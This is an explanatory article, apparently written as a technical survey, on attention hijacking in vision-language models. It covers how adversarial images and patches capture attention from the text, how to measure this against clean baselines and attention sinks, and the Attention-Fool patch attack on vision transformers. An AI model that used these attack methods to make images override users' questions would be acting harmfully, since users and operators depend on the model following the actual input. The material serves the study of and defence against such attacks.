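# Attention hijacking in vision-language transformers: how one input captures attention, what it does to the others, and whether attention maps reveal it

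## How image and text compete for attention in one model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and operate software from screenshots. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks in which each piece of the input draws information from other pieces through a mechanism called attention. In every attention operation, the model assigns weights that add up to 1, so giving more weight to one part of the input leaves less for the rest.

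Attention capture is a marked rise in the share of attention that some content receives, compared with a clean run. In attention hijacking, an adversary builds an input that captures attention, and the other inputs lose influence on the output. For example, a doctored photograph might make a model give the same reply whatever the user asks about it.

### From a picture and a question to an answer

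Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a VLM into three parts: a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them. LLaVA-1.5, an open model described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a useful example because its connector is simple. Suppose a user gives it a street photograph and asks what colour the bus is.

The vision encoder first processes the photograph without using the question. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, a list of numbers. Because the encoder is itself a transformer, each patch's vector also includes information from the rest of the picture.

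A small two-layer network then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which describes a bilingual model built on LLaVA-1.5, reports that 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers become 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix instead. The converted vectors are called image tokens. A token is one unit of input or output, either a word piece or a vector standing for part of an image, and the language model processes both kinds in the same way from here on.

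The model next joins everything into one sequence. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual order as the system prompt (standing instructions given before any user input), the image tokens, the user's instruction, and then the output so far. Several images typically sit together between the system prompt and the question, according to *RI-Prune* (2026).

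The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. Given the whole sequence, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and starts again. For an input sequence $S$ and an answer $Y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(Y \mid S) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid S, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens already written. Those tokens are now part of the input too, and they compete for attention with the image and the question.

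More recent models keep this design but change the details. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token and adds features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. This addition gives image information a route into the language model that attention maps don't show.

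### The arithmetic of attention

The definitions go back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. For each token the model computes three vectors. The query expresses what information would be useful to that token, the key is what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value is the content that the token passes on. To update token $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$ it has access to, which gives a score for each:

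$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the weights mix the values:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights $w_{ij}$ for a given token $i$ must add up to 1.

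Suppose, for example, that one image token and two text tokens each have a score of 1, so each receives a third of the attention. If the image token's score rises to 3, its weight rises to about 0.79 and each text token's weight falls to about 0.11. The text tokens lose about two thirds of their weight even though their keys and scores haven't changed. Because the exponential in softmax magnifies differences in score, a single token can receive nearly all the attention.

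Each layer of the model runs this operation several times in parallel and passes the result to the next layer. Each of these parallel operations is called a head and has its own learned way of making queries, keys and values. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 28 layers with 16 heads each for the small Qwen3-VL-2B, so that model computes 448 separate sets of weights for each token. An attention map is the table of all these weights for a given input.

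The attention share of a group of tokens is the sum of the attention weights on those tokens. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) measured how each answer token's attention was split between the image, the question and earlier answer tokens, with the three shares summing to 1. They averaged across heads, as is common. Averaging can hide capture, because a large shift in a few heads may barely change the average when hundreds of others stay the same.

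The sum-to-1 rule fixes the total attention weight in each head, but not the total influence that tokens have on the answer. The output depends on weights multiplied by values, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes very little. Each layer also adds the result of attention to the vector the token already had, so information gathered by earlier layers can still affect the answer.

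### The causal mask and the order of tokens

Language models of this type use a causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, and since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the softmax gives those tokens no weight.

In the bus example, the image comes before the question. The encoder processes the photograph without the question, and the mask inside the language model prevents image tokens from attending to the words that follow them. The image tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about the bus or the weather, and the model has to select the relevant details later, in the question and answer tokens. The system prompt and any earlier images can affect the image tokens because they precede the image.

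In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) loosened the causal mask, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones, in models trained with it. When image tokens could draw on later text, the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, rose from 32.0 to 38.5, but the score on OCR-VQA, a similar test, rose only from 22.5 to 23.0. The mask seems to lower scores, but how much depends heavily on the task.

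This asymmetry is useful to an attacker because a manipulated image can alter how the model represents the question, but the question cannot alter the image tokens. Kaduri and colleagues tested this route by asking InternVL2-76B, a large open VLM, to describe 80 photographs while they blocked chosen attention links by setting their weights to zero. They scored each description from 0 (no match) to 1 by how well its objects matched those in the model's normal description. With the answer tokens cut off from the image, the model still scored 0.4, using only what the question tokens had absorbed. With the question tokens cut off instead, it scored 0, although the answer tokens could still draw on the image directly. Blocking links puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so the score of 0 may partly reflect general breakdown. Breakdown cannot easily explain the 0.4, which shows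 that an image can shape an answer even when the answer tokens give it no attention.

### Designs without a shared softmax

Some models don't make text and image tokens compete in the same softmax. *Flamingo* (2022) keeps the language model's own layers frozen and inserts new cross-attention layers between them, where the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) contrast cross-attention with the LLaVA approach, which they call token insertion and describe as dominant. In a standard cross-attention layer, text tokens attend only to image tokens, and text-to-text attention happens in other layers with a separate softmax.

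One region of a picture can therefore take weight only from the rest of the picture, not from the question. The total share going to the image in such a layer is always 1, whether the photograph is clean or doctored, so it can't be used to tell whether the image is swamping the text. The image could still do so by contributing a very large update, and a test for this would have to measure the update's size.

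Image and text never compete for attention in a dual encoder, because each has its own transformer. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, calls this design a two-tower architecture. CLIP, the best-known dual encoder, is trained to bring the vectors of matching pictures and captions close together, and an attack on it works by moving the image's final vector. CLIP is also relevant here because LLaVA-1.5 uses its image tower as the vision encoder. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that VLMs can inherit the weaknesses of the encoders they are built from.

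The newer Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers in its language model. According to *ReLoop-UME*, 18 of them use linear attention, a method that takes less compute and does without the softmax over all tokens. The other six use full attention, so an ordinary attention map covers only a quarter of the layers. Findings from LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to a model like this.

### Perturbations, patches and access

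An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change, spread over an image, that an attacker has computed to alter the model's output. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size. Most image work measures that size with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so the perturbation must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

Budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because a digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 16/255 allows changes of up to 16, about 6% of the full range. Papers tend to call both imperceptible, though at 16/255 the noise can show in smooth areas such as sky. Each change is small, but the attacker may change all 338,688 values in an image of 336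 by 336 pixels.

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised region computed for the same purpose. The attacker can set its pixels to any values, but the area it covers is limited. A patch of 56 by 56 pixels that lines up with LLaVA-1.5's grid covers 16 of the 576 image patches, whereas a perturbation touches every one. Attention inside the vision encoder can spread the patch's effect from those 16 tokens to others. An attacker can also print a patch and put it in front of a camera.

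A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular output, and an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong output. A sponge input is meant to make the model more expensive to run, usually by prolonging its answer. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the output meets the attacker's stated goal. That goal can be strict or lax. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a success only when the reply matched the target text character for character.

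Attackers also differ in their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights and internal values, while black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. Of the 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box, with the rest in between or mixed. Reading an attention map requires white-box access, even if the attack didn't. For a closed commercial model, an outsider can show that an image led to an answer that didn't address the question, but not where the attention went.

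### One claim or three

The statement that an image hijacked a model's attention bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The simplest claim about attention hijacking is that attention moved, which a tester can check by comparing attention maps for the clean and altered inputs. A separate claim is that the other inputs lost influence. A tester can check this without a map, by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes too. The hardest claim to support is that the shift in attention caused the loss of influence. This requires intervening on the attention itself, with the input held fixed, and seeing how the answer changes.

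How much attention an input receives can differ from how much it influences the answer. Attention can go to a token whose value vector is close to zero, without harming anything else. A perturbation might also change what the image tokens pass on without changing the attention weights, so that the question loses its influence while the attention map looks normal. Attention and influence can also rise together without one causing the other. Wang and colleagues found that when perturbed images kept working under a new question, certain heads stayed focused on the image, and that this pattern broke down when the images failed. They rightly describe this as a correlation, since whatever makes an image decisive for the answer may raise its attention weights as a side effect. Jain and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, writing that an attack "might introduce features that unduly capture the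 model's attention", but report no measurement of it.

"Attention hijacking" has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for an attack in which an image overrides the text. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Hijackers*, use it for ordinary errors with no attacker, in which certain words of the user's instruction keep pulling the model's visual attention to uninformative parts of the image and the model then describes objects that are not there. They attribute up to 46.7% of such hallucinations to this effect. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) also uses "hijacking" for hallucination. In *Attention Hijackers*, text disturbs the reading of the image, which is the reverse of the adversarial case, so a result under one meaning is little evidence about the other.

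## Measuring how a model normally divides its attention

To show that an input captured attention, a tester needs a baseline from the same measurement on the same model, with nothing adversarial in the input. Attention is very uneven even without an attack. In several recent VLMs, the first token of the prompt receives more than 60% of the attention from the question's tokens, and a patch of empty background can receive more than the object the question is about. Someone who sees only the attention map of a suspect image could easily mistake either pattern for an attack.

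### Shares, per-token attention and ratios

For one token $i$, in one head of one layer, let $A_G$ be the attention share of a group of tokens $G$. Per-token attention, $a_G$, divides that share by the number of tokens in the group:

$$A_G = \sum_{j \in G} w_{ij}, \qquad a_G = \frac{A_G}{|G|}$$

Either quantity can go into an image-to-text ratio. The two ratios differ by a factor that depends only on the token counts:

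$$\frac{a_{\text{img}}}{a_{\text{txt}}} = \frac{A_{\text{img}}}{A_{\text{txt}}} \cdot \frac{|\text{txt}|}{|\text{img}|}$$

Suppose that 576 image tokens receive 0.48 of an answer token's attention, 40 question tokens receive 0.32, and the system prompt and earlier answer tokens receive the remaining 0.20. The image receives 1.5 times as much attention as the question in total, but the average question token receives 9.6 times as much as the average image token (0.32/40 = 0.008, compared with 0.48/576 ≈ 0.00083).

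Suppose a paper reports an image-to-text ratio of 1.5 after an attack. If this is a ratio of shares, the split is the same as before the attack. If it is a per-token ratio, the image's share is now 1.5 × 576/40 = 21.6 times the question's, and the question's share has dropped from 0.32 to about 0.035 (assuming the other tokens still hold 0.20). An attacker can also optimise such a ratio directly, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

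*When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses two related indices. The modality dominance index is text's per-token attention divided by that of the other input, so it is 9.6 in the example. The attention efficiency index is text's share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens. Counting only the image and the question, text has 40% of the attention and 6.5% of the tokens, which gives about 6.2. Text cannot receive more than 100% of the attention, so this second index cannot exceed 15.4 here, and a longer question would lower that limit. Wu and colleagues describe both indices as diagnostic statistics and warn against reading them as causal measures of a modality's importance.

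### Choices that change the number

Anyone measuring attention must choose which tokens' attention to count. Chen and colleagues, in their work on pruning image tokens, added up the attention from every token in the answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, used the question tokens, before the model had written anything. The choice matters because, as Kaduri and colleagues showed, question tokens absorb image information that later shapes the answer. The first answer token is the safest place to compare a clean run with an attacked one, since the input up to that point differs only in the image. Attention from later answer tokens may differ simply because the two answers have diverged. A tester can avoid this by feeding the same fixed answer through the model with each image.

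Studies also differ in the total they use to calculate attention shares. Chen and colleagues make the attention weights on the system prompt, image, instruction and earlier output add up to 1. Wu and colleagues rescale the weights so that those on the input tokens alone add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues mostly report each image token's share of the attention within the image, which helps find the parts of the image that get the most attention but cannot show whether the image as a whole gained attention relative to the text.

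*Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages attention over heads, then layers, then generated tokens, to get one number each for the image, prompt and generated text. These numbers are a reasonable summary of ordinary behaviour, but they are poor at detecting a change in a single head. If one of 448 heads raised its image share from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall average would rise by less than 0.002.

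Taking the maximum avoids this dilution. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) uses both approaches for Qwen3.5, at the full-attention layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. It compares the head-averaged map for a phrase with the true outline of the object, and separately checks whether the most-attended image token lies inside that outline. A maximum can reveal capture by a small patch, but it also responds to any token that draws heavy attention in every run.

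Even the order of averaging affects the result. For the last two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wu and colleagues report a text-to-image attention ratio of 15.63 per token, which they compute from per-sample averages. Dividing their average attention shares by their average token counts instead gives about 12.

Some papers report attention scores from before the softmax converts them into shares. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that text tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B had average scores about 2.5 times those of image tokens when the model produced its first answer token. The higher text scores are informative, but the ratio has no fixed meaning because softmax depends on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 5 and 2 and scores of 10 and 4 both have a ratio of 2.5, but the first pair gives weights of about 20 to 1 and the second about 400 to 1.

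### From early layers to deep ones

Chen and colleagues measured the best-known baseline by running LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question answering and reasoning tasks. They called the first 2 of the model's 32 layers shallow and the other 30 deep. In the deep layers, the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and each of its tokens received on average 472 times as much as an image token. The imbalance was mild in the shallow layers, where an image token received on average half as much attention as a system-prompt token on captioning tasks.

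Wu and colleagues measured three models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that leaves out questions answerable from the text alone. The table shows what share of the attention on input tokens goes to the image.

| Model | Image tokens (average) | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 0.825 | 0.405 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3,584 | 0.951 | 0.652 | 0.544 |
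| Kimi-VL-A3B | 414 | 0.285 | 0.453 | 0.526 |

In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the image starts with most of the attention and loses much of it in deeper layers. In Kimi-VL, the image's share normally rises with depth, a pattern that would look suspicious in the other two models. The per-token results for Kimi-VL need caution because the reported figures disagree. The main results put the per-token ratio of text to image attention in the last two layers at 28.39 to 1, but the averages in the appendix imply about 2.8 to 1, so the larger figure is probably an error.

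The two studies also disagree about LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the system prompt receives 85% of the attention in the deep layers, the image can receive at most 15%, yet Wu and colleagues found 28% to 41% in the middle and last layers. The studies' different denominators don't explain the gap, because leaving out earlier output tokens could not raise the image's share above 15%. The gap may exist because the studies used different questions and grouped the layers differently. Whatever the reason, measuring a new baseline with the tester's own prompts is better than relying on a published figure.

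Pruning experiments test whether a model's performance depends on the image tokens that get so little attention. Chen and colleagues removed half of the image tokens after layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5-13B without lowering its average score over several tasks. *STAR* (2025) found that pruning in the earliest layers loses useful visual information and that pruning works better in intermediate layers. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) found that the information in all visual tokens falls towards zero in deep layers, where selecting tokens by attention worked no better than selecting them at random. A jump in the image's share of attention near the end of the model is therefore weaker evidence that the image influences the output than the same jump halfway through.

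Attention also may not reliably show which parts of the image matter. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) reports that attention inside the language model is shifted away from the important image tokens and dispersed, so the paper ranks image tokens by the vision encoder's attention instead.

The pattern also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) found that attention to image tokens fell sharply in the deeper layers during image understanding, but stayed high throughout during image generation, when the model also draws on the image tokens it has already produced.

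### Heads that find the object

Two studies suggest that a small number of attention heads carry much of the image information a model needs for its answer. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) identifies a few "localization heads" that consistently pick out the region a phrase refers to, across different images. To find them, it first sums each head's attention to the image and keeps only the heads that attend mainly to the image. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces how image information moves to text tokens. It finds that the important heads are in the middle to late layers, with a select few active across different samples.

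A large image share alone does not identify such a head, because the attention may go to an irrelevant patch. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, first discard heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention. For the rest they compute the visual non-sink ratio, the part of the head's image attention that goes to ordinary image tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{img},\, j \notin \text{sinks}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{img}} w_{ij}}$$

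Heads with a high ratio tended to focus on the object in question, while heads with a low ratio had scattered patterns.

A tester can select these heads on clean images and then track the same heads on suspect images. The order matters because, with hundreds of heads to choose from, a search that starts from the attacked map will nearly always find a few whose attention shifted.

### Attention sinks

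An attention sink is a token that draws much attention in ordinary use though it carries little relevant content. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies and found sinks in nearly every kind of transformer. Sinks tend to be the first token, strong delimiters and words with little meaning in text, and patches of plain background in images. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads.

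The survey also gives a threshold rule. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, token $j$ counts as a sink if the attention it receives from all tokens together exceeds $\tau$ times the average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_{ij} > \tau \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_{ik}$$

Su and colleagues mention 1,000 as a value for $\tau$. Because each token's weights sum to 1, the average on the right is 1, and no token in a sequence shorter than 1,000 tokens could meet the threshold. A tester therefore has to choose the threshold based on the input's length. High attention is only half of the definition, because a token that receives high attention because it shows the answer is not a sink.

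In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found that certain image tokens drew heavy attention at the same positions whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". Most of these sink tokens lay in the background. Blocking the text from attending to them barely changed the model's scores, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. The value vectors help explain this. Despite their large attention weights, the sinks had far smaller measured contributions to the text tokens than other image tokens did.

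Some sinks do carry content. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated sinks that arise in the language model from those that come from the vision encoder. In LLaVA-7B, an ordinary image token received 0.15% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27% and an encoder sink 1.13%. (These look like shares of the attention within the image, since 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% account for most of the total.) The encoder sinks, typically three to five per image, held a coarse summary of the scene. The model did well on questions about the whole picture when given only these tokens, but it did better on questions about local detail without them. An attack that alters an encoder sink could therefore do more damage than Kang's masking result suggests.

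Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest recent baseline. They examined ten VLMs on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. The table shows six of the models, each at the layer where sinks are strongest, excluding the first quarter of the layers.

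| Model | Language model inside | Sinks per image | Their share of in-image attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 0.63 |

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, so the difference between 2% and 24% probably comes from the language model. The position of the text sink also varies with the language model. It is the first token in models built on Qwen3 and Mistral, but a newline in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B.

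The choice of layer also matters. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, the sinks appear about halfway through the network and last until the second-to-last layer. Qwen3-VL-8B's most-attended image token lay on the right object in 80% of images at the best layer, but in none at the layer where sinks peak. Pixtral has one sink at a fixed grid position in nearly every layer, so its raw attention map was unreliable for locating the object at every layer.

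Zhang and colleagues then removed the visual sinks by editing the part of each visual sink's key that resembles the text sink's key. In the four affected models that use full attention in every layer, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. An image can therefore take a noticeable amount of attention from the text, or lose it to the text, with almost no effect on accuracy.

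Gemma-4 is the exception because most of its layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. When a large image separates the question from the text sink, the question tokens can no longer attend to the sink in those layers, and a few image tokens take its place. These image tokens have values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's output noticeably, so the finding that sinks are harmless does not apply to this family.

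### Ordinary changes that look like hijacking

To tell whether an attack caused a bright spot in an image's attention map, the tester needs a map of the same image without the adversarial content, made with the same prompt and settings. If the spot appears in both maps, it is weak evidence of an attack. Changing the question cannot separate a sink from an attack, because the spot may stay in either case. Zhang and colleagues found that the set of sinks hardly changed when they replaced the V\* questions with a generic prompt, and adversarial content built to override every question would also keep its attention when the question changed.

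The image's share of attention also depends on the length of the text. In the earlier example, the image received 0.48 of the attention and the 40 question tokens received 0.32. If the question were three times as long and the scores stayed the same, the image's share would fall to about 0.29. Long answers have the same effect, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Look on Demand*, because each new text token enlarges the denominator while the number of image tokens stays fixed. If an attack prolongs the answer, the image's average share over the whole answer will fall even if nothing else about the model's behaviour changed.

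Higher resolution, by contrast, increases the image's share of attention because it adds image tokens. LLaVA-style models turn an image of 672 by 672 pixels into 2,304 tokens instead of 576. If the scores stayed the same, the image's share in the example would rise from 0.48 to 0.79 and the question's would fall from 0.32 to 0.13. In many newer models, the token count varies with the picture. Qwen3-VL used about 3,300 image tokens for a V\* photograph and about 12,400 for one from HR-Bench, another high-resolution benchmark. The effect is especially strong in Gemma-4. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the sliding window, a third to a half of the question's attention in the layers that use it moved back to the text. Saving an attacked file at a higher resolution than the original could therefore shift attention from the text to the image even if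 the attack itself had no effect.

Dividing by the number of tokens does not make attention comparable between inputs with different token counts. When Wu and colleagues randomly dropped 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token in the last two layers fell from 15.63 to 3.49. The ratio would have stayed the same if the scores had not changed, and fallen tenfold if the image's total share had not changed. The actual drop was between the two, so neither total share nor attention per token is a reliable measure when token counts differ. Clean and attacked images must therefore be compared at the same size, with the same number of image tokens and the same text length.

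Random noise of equal size rules out one more explanation, that any disturbance of the pixels would have moved the attention. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\delta$ the adversarial perturbation and $\eta$ random noise. The tester compares two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = A_{\text{img}}(x + \delta) - A_{\text{img}}(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{rand}} = A_{\text{img}}(x + \eta) - A_{\text{img}}(x)$$

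The noise has to match the perturbation in the typical size of its changes as well as their upper limit. An attack limited to 8/255 may change most pixel values by the full amount, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 changes them by only about 4/255 on average. Shuffling the perturbation's values among the pixels keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern. Several shuffles give a spread of values for $\Delta_{\text{rand}}$, and only a $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ well outside that spread supports a claim of capture. For an adversarial patch, the equivalent control is a harmless patch of the same size in the same place.

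Comparing each image with its own twin also controls for the large natural variation between inputs. In clean runs of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, Wu and colleagues found text-to-image attention ratios per token ranging from 0.7 to 15.6. Two ordinary biology questions put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave image shares of 54% and 28%. An attacked image with either share would look normal or abnormal depending on which clean image it was compared with.

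In the same data, LLaVA depended most on the image when the image received the smallest share of attention, so a low share is not a reliable sign that the model ignored the picture. In the fifth of samples where text's lead over the image in attention was largest, removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10%. In the fifth where the lead was smallest, removing it raised accuracy from 15% to 20%. The groups may have been small, since nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 5%, and Wu and colleagues urge caution about a result from one model and one benchmark.

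## Why a single token can capture most of the attention

Attention sinks hold a large share of a model's attention without any attacker. An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately, because a token needs only a moderate lead in score to take nearly all of a query's attention. Getting that lead for many queries at once is harder, but 2022 research on vision-only transformers explains how one small patch can do so.

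### The lead a token needs

Suppose $n$ tokens compete for the attention of one query, and all have the same score except one, whose score is higher by $\Delta$. The weight $w$ of that token, and the lead it needs to reach a given weight, are

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}, \qquad \Delta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The table gives the results for 600 tokens. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder processes a similar number, with 576 image patches and a class token, which is an extra vector that summarises the whole image.

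| Lead in score | Share of the attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6.4 | 50% |
| 8.6 | 90% |
| 11.0 | 99% |

A token's share of attention barely rises over the first few points of lead, then rises steeply. A longer input protects only slightly against this, since going from 600 to 12,000 tokens would add just 3 points to each of the last three leads.

An existing sink doesn't offer much protection either. Suppose a text sink holds 60% of the attention and about 600 ordinary tokens share the rest equally. A new token then needs a lead of about 7.3 over the ordinary tokens to take half of the attention, compared with 6.4 without the sink. The sink's share would fall from 60% to 30%.

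Whether a lead of this size is realistic depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors and the angle between them. If the numbers in each vector are typically about 1 in size, each vector has a length of about $\sqrt{d_k}$, and the score is about $\sqrt{d_k}$ times the cosine of the angle. With 128 numbers per vector, the highest possible score is about 11.3. A key with a cosine of 0.76 scores 8.6, while keys at right angles to the query score 0. A key of ordinary length can therefore take 90% of the attention if it points in roughly the same direction as the query, and a longer key can do so with a smaller cosine.

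### Why one key can win nearly every query

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that in trained vision transformers, a key that matches one query well often matches the others well too. The queries lie in one cluster and the keys in another, far from the first. All the queries are therefore in the same direction from the keys, so moving one key that way raises its score for nearly all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would take it further from others.

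One study of how a single token can capture most of the attention uses a simplified model with one attention head. Each token $x_i$ is a list of $d_k$ random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Its query is $-c\,x_i$ and its key is $c\,x_i$, so the queries and keys cluster on opposite sides of zero. Here $c$ is the scale of the projections, the matrices that turn a token into its query and key. The attacker may change one token, by at most $\epsilon$ in each number, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token at least 99% of their attention.

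Subtracting $\epsilon$ from every number in the token moves its key towards the queries. From the definitions of query, key and score, the token's score for query $i$ then rises by

$$\frac{c^2 \epsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m=1}^{d_k} x_{im} \;\approx\; c^2\, \epsilon\, \mu\, \sqrt{d_k}$$

If $c$, $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ are all 1, the score rises by about 8 with 64 dimensions and by about 16 with 256. Doubling the projection scale quadruples the increase. If the inputs are centred, so that $\mu$ is 0, the same change raises the score for about half of the queries and lowers it for the rest. Lovisotto and colleagues found the same three effects in simulations, where a smaller change was enough to capture attention when the projections were larger, the dimension was higher or the inputs were further from centred.

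Trained models tend to meet all three conditions. Their dimensions are fairly high, the normalisation step before attention usually leaves the inputs off centre, and training enlarges the projections. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices (the most they can stretch a vector) is about 61, up from 0.8 before training. It is about 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training method.

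### Why ordinary attacks mostly miss the weights

A standard white-box attack calculates how each pixel affects the model's error, changes the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats. A change to the input can alter an attention head's output in two ways, and the product rule separates them:

$$d o_i = \sum_j (d w_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_j w_{ij}\, (d v_j)$$

The first term is the effect of changed attention weights, and the second is the effect of changed values. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the corresponding gradients in several trained models and found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. In the last layer of the ViT and DeiT models, it was roughly 2 to 10 times smaller. An attack that follows the overall gradient therefore mostly changes the values that the patch's token passes on and does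 little to change the attention weights.

The softmax causes this imbalance. A small rise in a token's score increases its attention weight $w$ at a rate of $w(1-w)$. That rate is 0.25 for a token with half of the attention, but only 0.0017 for one with an equal share among 600 and 0.01 for one that already has 99%. If a patch starts with an equal share, raising its score by one point adds less than 0.3 percentage points of attention. The gradient at that starting point is almost no help in predicting that a lead of 8.6 points would give the patch 90% of the attention.

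A failed standard attack is weak evidence that a model resists attention capture. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where a standard perturbation of a whole image barely changed the attention maps of DeiT-S, a smaller DeiT model. The perturbation was very faint, with a budget below 1/255, which may also explain the small change.

Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the small gradient by using the scores before the softmax. Their attack, Attention-Fool, keeps the usual objective of causing an error and adds the objective of raising the score of the patch's key. One version raises the key's average score over all queries, and another raises only its score for the class token's query, because these classifiers use the class token to collect evidence for their answer.

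### One patch against image classifiers

They tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels and sat in the top left corner, where it filled exactly one token. It covered 0.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image and 0.17% of a 384 by 384 pixel image. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly under the stronger of two search methods, for all three kinds of patch.

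| Model | No patch | Ordinary patch | With attention objective, all queries | With attention objective, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B at 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B at 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

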